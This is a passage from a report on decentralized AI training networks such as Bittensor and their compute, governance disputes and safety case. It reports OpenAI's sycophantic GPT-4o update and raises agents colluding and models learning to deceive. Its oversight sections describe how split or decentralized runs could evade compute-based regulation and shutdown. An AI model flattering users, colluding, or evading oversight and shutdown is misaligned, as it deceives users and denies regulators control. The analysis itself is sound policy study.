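Several subnets rent out computing power to paying customers. TAO Times' *Jason Calacanis Backed Bittensor Fund*, a November 2025 newsletter, put their combined revenue at about $20 million a year. This revenue is better evidence of demand than a token's price, because customers are paying for something they want to use. But it is much smaller than the subsidy from newly issued TAO, which was worth around $440 million a year across all of Bittensor at the March 2026 price.

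### SingularityNET and Gensyn

SingularityNET's main recent releases are tools for building AI. At a conference in Lisbon on November 13, 2025, the ASI Alliance announced Hyperon Alpha 1 and the ASI:Chain DevNet, a trial network for developers. The alliance promised that the two would "enable anyone to start building connected, human-like AI".

Hyperon Alpha 1 has two main parts, Atomspace and MeTTa. Atomspace stores knowledge as linked facts and concepts that programs can search and alter. MeTTa is the programming language planned for ASI:Chain, and the release included several versions of the software that runs it. A researcher could use these parts to build a reasoning system, but would have to supply much of the intelligence. None of these parts is a trained model whose test scores could be compared with Covenant-72B's.

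The two releases also did not work together at first. When Sandra (2025) asked on the Hyperon forum whether the framework could run on the trial network, the first reply was "not yet". Goertzel's argument for safety depends on using the two together, which was still a plan when they were released.

ASI:Cloud is closer to an ordinary business. It rents graphics chips to developers and runs AI models for them. The alliance announced in December 2025 that the service had left its trial phase and was handling customers' work. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes it as the alliance's "revenue engine", with the alliance's token as the means of payment. Customers can sign up without anyone's permission, as they can at many conventional cloud companies, but this does little to spread out ownership of the machines.

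Gensyn has moved away from training. With RL Swarm paused, its main product is Delphi, the prediction market. BlockEden.xyz described Delphi as a layer for matching computing jobs, which is much closer to Gensyn's original plan than to Gensyn's own description of the product. Running a model to settle a bet takes far less computing than training one, so even heavy use of Delphi would not show that the network could assemble enough chips for a large training run. Gensyn's more substantial contribution so far is probably Verde.

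### INTELLECT and Consilience

Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained large models over the internet before Covenant AI did, but they used approved participants. The table compares their runs with Covenant-72B, Orion-100B and Meta's conventional model. Most of the compute figures are calculated with the six-operations formula. The test scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran the same tests on each model.

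| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Open to strangers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | No | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | No | 65.6% |

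MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Consilience scored no better than that, despite using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Its score comes from an early version in a continuing project, and Covenant-72B also had a final training stage on better text, which improved its results on harder tests. Even so, the gap shows that a network can assemble the chips and complete a training run but still produce a weak model.

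INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 chips at 14 sites. Prime Intellect listed the AI company Hugging Face and several computing firms among the contributors, so organizations already working in AI or computing supplied much of the power. Each exchange took about 8 minutes, compared with 70 seconds for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger. Most of the speedup came from better compression.

Prime Intellect built its next model, INTELLECT-2, by improving QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training makes responses like its successful ones more likely. This suits a scattered network better than pre-training does, because machines can generate attempts independently, and using a version of the model a few steps out of date does little harm. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts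 used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster to train the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, thinks the success of that run could lead to larger decentralized ones. That may be right, but the choice also suggests that Prime Intellect, which had experience with both methods, found a central cluster more practical for training a stronger model.

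### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times more. Covenant-72B, finished three months later, used an amount of compute within the same range as the earlier decentralized runs, so it did little to narrow the gap.

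The compute used in decentralized training had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Decentralized growth may already have slowed. Another year of 20-fold growth would have put the record at about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, about 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but no decentralized run with a known total has come close.

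Epoch AI does not think internet speeds will be the main obstacle, since the exchanges can still be compressed further and overlapped with training. Spreading a run over more sites wastes some compute. With DiLoCo, the Google method on which SparseLoCo builds, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a third. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need six times as much compute for the same result, which is a large increase but much smaller than the 1,000-fold gap.

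The harder problem is persuading enough people to contribute chips. Plenty exist outside any one data center, since even the largest holds less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI looked at two precedents for how much of that power an open network might attract. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the level of GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data center capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

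These precedents suggest that decentralized networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, and could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. To catch up by 2031, they would therefore have to do almost as well as Bitcoin, which pays its miners for a single standardized calculation and has been growing since 2009. The leading companies can build more efficient data centers and have little reason to train over the public internet. Epoch AI therefore expects decentralized training to remain behind for the rest of the decade, though perhaps not very far behind in what its models can do, because better chips and methods make a given level of ability cheaper every year.

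The starting point for this growth may be lower than Epoch AI assumed. It credited Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading data center. This figure is best read as the network's capacity, because training Covenant-72B at that speed would have taken about six days. An 80-day run implies an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, over 4,000 times less than the same data center.

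## Whether decentralization makes advanced AI safer

For open networks to make advanced AI safer, control must actually be dispersed, and dispersing it must stop small groups from misusing the AI. The harm this prevents must not be outweighed by harm from openness, which could make accidents more likely or let more people misuse the AI. People must also still be able to notice dangerous behavior and stop it. Goertzel is the only founder discussed here who defends anything like the whole claim, but the other projects have tested parts of it, sometimes unintentionally.

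### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare announced that the company, which is behind Covenant-72B, was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported Dare's claim that Steeves still controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing large token sales to pressure the company.

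Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards and no privileges beyond those of any TAO holder (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their miners' rewards. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not answer the broader charge that he controlled upgrades.

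Both men could be partly right about the rewards. Under the flow-based rule then in force, selling a subnet's tokens reduced the subnet's income, so a founder with large holdings could hurt a subnet without any special privileges.

Critics attacked Covenant's own sales. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* quoted a community member who alleged that Dare had sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO while leaving. The Defiant noted that nobody had independently verified the claim and that Dare had not addressed it. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* then pointed to two blockchain transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, made within hours of the announcement and worth roughly $10 million. TAO Daily is sympathetic to Bittensor, but anyone can check the transfers on the public blockchain. They don't establish a motive, since someone might sell after losing faith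 in the network or simply to cash out.

Bittensor's documentation supports part of Dare's case. According to *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations, and there is no voting on the blockchain. This does not establish Dare's allegation that Steeves controls the other keyholders. But it makes little difference to the safety claim whether one person or three can rewrite the rules.

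### What Bittensor changed afterwards

The network soon gained the power that Steeves had said he lacked. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week* describes a new operation that stops the flow of new TAO to a chosen subnet. Steeves presented it as a temporary measure against subnets that take rewards without producing much, until the network had automatic rules to deal with them. The operation made control more centralized, though it does not contradict his earlier denial.

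Another change made it possible to take a subnet away from its owner. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that in July 2026 Bittensor began to use a score called conviction to decide who owns subnets more than a year old. The score starts at zero when someone locks up a subnet's tokens, then rises toward the number of tokens locked. At the rate in force that July, it reached 63% of that number after about 43 days. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that Steeves planned to use the system first on Covenant's three subnets, so that the community could take them back.

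Under the original rule, everyone's combined conviction had to exceed 10% of the subnet's tokens. Since August, according to Taostats' *Conviction*, the challenger's account alone has needed a conviction score above 18% of the eligible tokens and higher than any other account's. If a subnet has 1 million eligible tokens and a challenger locks 250,000, the challenger's score would pass 180,000 after about 55 days at July's rate. A coalition can win by adding its tokens to the same account, but one rich investor can also win alone.

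Bittensor has also designed a voting system for the whole network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would require two of the three keyholders to approve a proposal before it went to a panel of at most 32 reviewers, half of them major stakeholders and half owners of leading subnets. The proposal would take effect after one or two days unless a majority of the panel voted against it. Only about 20 selected people could make proposals. The system would place a real but narrow check on the keyholders.

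In spring 2026 Steeves said this system would arrive in the summer and the foundation would then dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. In August the system was not yet in use, and RaoFoundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)* shows an upgrade that still needed the keyholders' signatures. Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists upgrades up to October, does not mention a launch. Control of the network has therefore not changed since Dare complained, although control of individual subnets has become more open to challenge.

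### Ocean Protocol's exit from the ASI Alliance

SingularityNET's alliance also had a dispute over control. Ocean Protocol withdrew on October 9, 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and its own token policy. The alliance replied that "transitions are natural", according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

In November, Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a proposed class action in New York against Ocean's foundation, its founders and two related organizations. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*, they allege that Ocean had promised to reserve hundreds of millions of tokens for community rewards, which OceanDAO, an organization Ocean called fully decentralized, would distribute automatically. They say Ocean instead moved OceanDAO's assets to a company in the Cayman Islands, converted about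 661 million of its tokens into 286 million of the alliance's, and sold some 263 million of those, more than a tenth of the alliance's tokens then in circulation.

Ocean contests the claims. Its lawyer called the suit "very strange" and suggested it was written for social media. In a post collected by Bubblemaps, Ocean's foundation said the community tokens did not belong to the alliance and that OceanDAO was never a party to the merger agreement. Goertzel said some of Ocean's actions were a very unpleasant surprise to him, but left the legal questions to the lawyers.

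The latest report on Law360's case page, *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, is dated February 26, 2026. The founders had asked to be released from the suit, arguing that a Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over the decentralized organization. The alliance has continued without Ocean, and Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists three members, including Fetch.ai and SingularityNET.

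Neither dispute involved a dangerous AI system, and a court may yet reject Fetch.ai's account. But in both cases, insiders accused other insiders of controlling something that the public had been told nobody controlled. The argument about jurisdiction also suggests that victims may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible, a problem that would matter far more after an AI accident.

### Misuse by a few and misuse by many

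If a network managed to disperse control, its members could stop a founder from shutting out rivals or quietly changing a shared service for his own benefit. They would have much less control over a model whose weights the network had published, because a government could download it and adapt it for surveillance without their permission.

The network would not restrain AI built elsewhere either. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method developed on the networks. People can switch to an open alternative if a company overcharges them or cuts them off, but the company can still misuse its own stronger model.

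Kryś and colleagues nonetheless take the benefits seriously. Cheap, collectively owned models could make people and countries less dependent on a few suppliers. Networks could also train on private data, such as recordings from cars, without the owners handing it over. These are good reasons to want such networks, but they concern political power and privacy more than whether an advanced AI behaves safely.

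Openness also gives powerful models to more people, some of whom will be careless or malicious. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models people could get anyway. For now this is probably small, because companies already publish models better than Covenant-72B. It would grow if those companies stopped publishing models while the decentralized networks continued to.

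A decentralized network can add to the risk without matching the largest companies' computing power. It can start with a strong published model and improve it with reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues note that this later stage of training particularly suits machines spread across different locations.

The payment rules could make accidents more likely too. In the Teutonic contest on Bittensor, a model wins by predicting text more accurately. A challenger that predicted slightly better would win even if it was also more willing to explain how to commit a crime. A subnet's owner could add safety tests to the scoring, but would have to design them well, and miners would have a financial incentive to find ways around them.

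### The case for visible computing power

The main objection to decentralized AI is that it could remove one of the few practical ways for governments to oversee the technology. The largest training runs use well over 100 megawatts, as much electricity as about 80,000 households. Few organizations can afford the data centers these runs require, and the data centers are hard to hide. A government can therefore find out who can train the most powerful models, set rules for those organizations and, in an emergency, order them to stop.

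Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed and decentralized training, two ways of spreading out a training run. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several data centers, so a government still knows whom to contact. In decentralized training, a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote, but several were aiming for it.

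Such a network could be very hard to stop. Newcomers could join without permission and get the current model from other participants. If some machines failed, the rest would reorganize and continue. Engineers want this because home and rented computers often drop out, but it would also let the network survive a government seizing many of its machines.

At present, some control over a model remains possible after its weights are published, because running a large model for millions of users still takes a lot of specialized hardware, usually in a data center. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network able to run models as well as train them could remove this last point of intervention. Some builders want something close to that. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* describes the goal for Bittensor's blockchain as "harder to shut down, harder to control". This is meant to protect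 the network from capture, but it would also hinder a regulator with a good reason to intervene.

Decentralized training methods could also help developers evade regulation, even those with no interest in an open network. Some proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computing. A developer could evade them by splitting one run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job. Constant traffic between the parts would ordinarily reveal the split, but the machines training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could exchange them even less often.

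### How well the replies work

One reply is that decentralized training runs are too small to worry about, since they use about a thousandth of the compute of the leading runs. Epoch AI agrees that many proposals for regulating AI can work as long as this gap remains, but adds that such rules already can't effectively reach models small enough to train on these networks. The gap weakens the case for decentralization just as much, because networks this small can't prevent a few companies from dominating advanced AI.

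Some experts think the worry is exaggerated even for larger runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information about large customers. This is a good answer for companies that spread training over several data centers, but a weaker one for a network of thousands of strangers, which the article dismisses mainly because the internet is too slow for the largest runs. Covenant-72B has since been trained over the internet in a run much larger than the article's 10-billion-parameter example, though still far smaller than the largest runs. The article also warns that reinforcement learning, which needs less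 communication, could make monitoring harder.

Supporters can also point out that blockchains are public. Bittensor users traced the transfers attributed to Dare within hours, whereas outsiders can rarely follow money inside a private company. But a blockchain records payments, stakes and scores under account names that don't have to identify anyone, and these records don't show whether a model has learned to deceive its users. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could also use the published training methods without a public blockchain.

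The last reply is that outsiders can inspect open models. This helps because independent researchers can test a published model without the developer's permission and may find problems the developer missed or hid. However, nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to rule out hidden dangers, which is one of Goertzel's reasons for preferring Hyperon. Finding a problem also does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

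### A failure at a centralized lab

Supporters of decentralization can also point to the failures of centralized developers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because users who tried it had responded positively.

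The episode undermines any argument for centralized AI that assumes a large company can reliably predict how its own systems will behave. It also supports the complaint that a few organizations take risks on everyone else's behalf, since OpenAI alone decided to release the update.

A decentralized network might not have done better. Bittensor and its competitors have not trained models as capable as OpenAI's, so their lack of a comparable failure is weak evidence that they are safer. A network that paid for whatever its users liked could easily make the same mistake. Goertzel's vision carries a further risk, because ASI:Chain would encourage many agents to share information and work together, and they might do so for harmful ends. Goertzel would reply that reputations, stakes and readable reasoning would restrain them, but this can't be tested until the full network exists.

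As a single organization, OpenAI had the authority to restore the previous version of the model, and it could do so for everyone because it ran the model on computers it controlled. Such control helps only if someone notices the danger and is willing to act, and a company may hesitate when withdrawing a model is expensive.

For an open run like the one that produced Covenant-72B, several parties could interfere, but none could stop everything.

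| Action | Who could take it | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all contributions | The validator with the most stake | Updates to the shared model | Training on each participant's copy |
| Close the storage accounts | Cloudflare | The exchange of updates | The whole run, after a move to another provider |
| Cut off new TAO | Bittensor's keyholders | Most of the pay | Training by anyone willing to work unpaid |

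Together, these actions would probably have ended the Covenant-72B run, because few people would keep paying about $50 an hour for chips without a reward. But each action depends on a part of the system that was still centralized. If Bittensor replaced the storage company, the leading validator and the keyholders with dispersed alternatives, it would become more decentralized, as it intends, but would lose the most practical ways to stop a training run.

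Bittensor's planned voting system would be a slow substitute for an emergency switch. Once two keyholders agreed to a proposal, 24 votes from a full panel of 32 could put it into effect almost immediately. Otherwise, the panel's review would take at least 24 hours. A network could give someone an emergency switch, but its members would then have to trust whoever held it.

### The projects' own safeguards

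Most of the safeguards these projects describe protect the network from cheats. Gauntlet rejects useless contributions to a model, and Verde catches a provider who does not follow the customer's instructions. Bittensor tests each upgrade on a copy of the live network before releasing it. Its software also lets people limit what an AI agent may spend and which subnets it may use, and refuses any transaction that breaks those limits. This could prevent an expensive mistake, but the limits do not cover the advice the agent gives or the programs it writes.

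The proofs and time locks Goertzel plans for ASI:Chain address the behavior of AI systems more directly, but they can't count as evidence that the network is safe until they work on the full network.

The published comparison of Covenant-72B with models from single developers is also little help in judging safety, because its seven tests measure knowledge, common sense and reasoning. A model could do well on all of them and still give a user instructions for making a weapon.

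A fair safety comparison would need models of similar ability that are equally open. If researchers compared Covenant-72B with a model that a company keeps on its own servers, they might only be measuring the effect of publishing the weights. INTELLECT-2 would allow a fairer comparison because the model it started from, QwQ-32B, was already public. Researchers could test both for dangerous answers, hidden behavior and resistance to tampering.

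Even then, the cause of any difference might be hard to establish. Kryś and colleagues cite capability tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether decentralized training or the reinforcement learning itself caused this. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same training in a single data center and compare the results.
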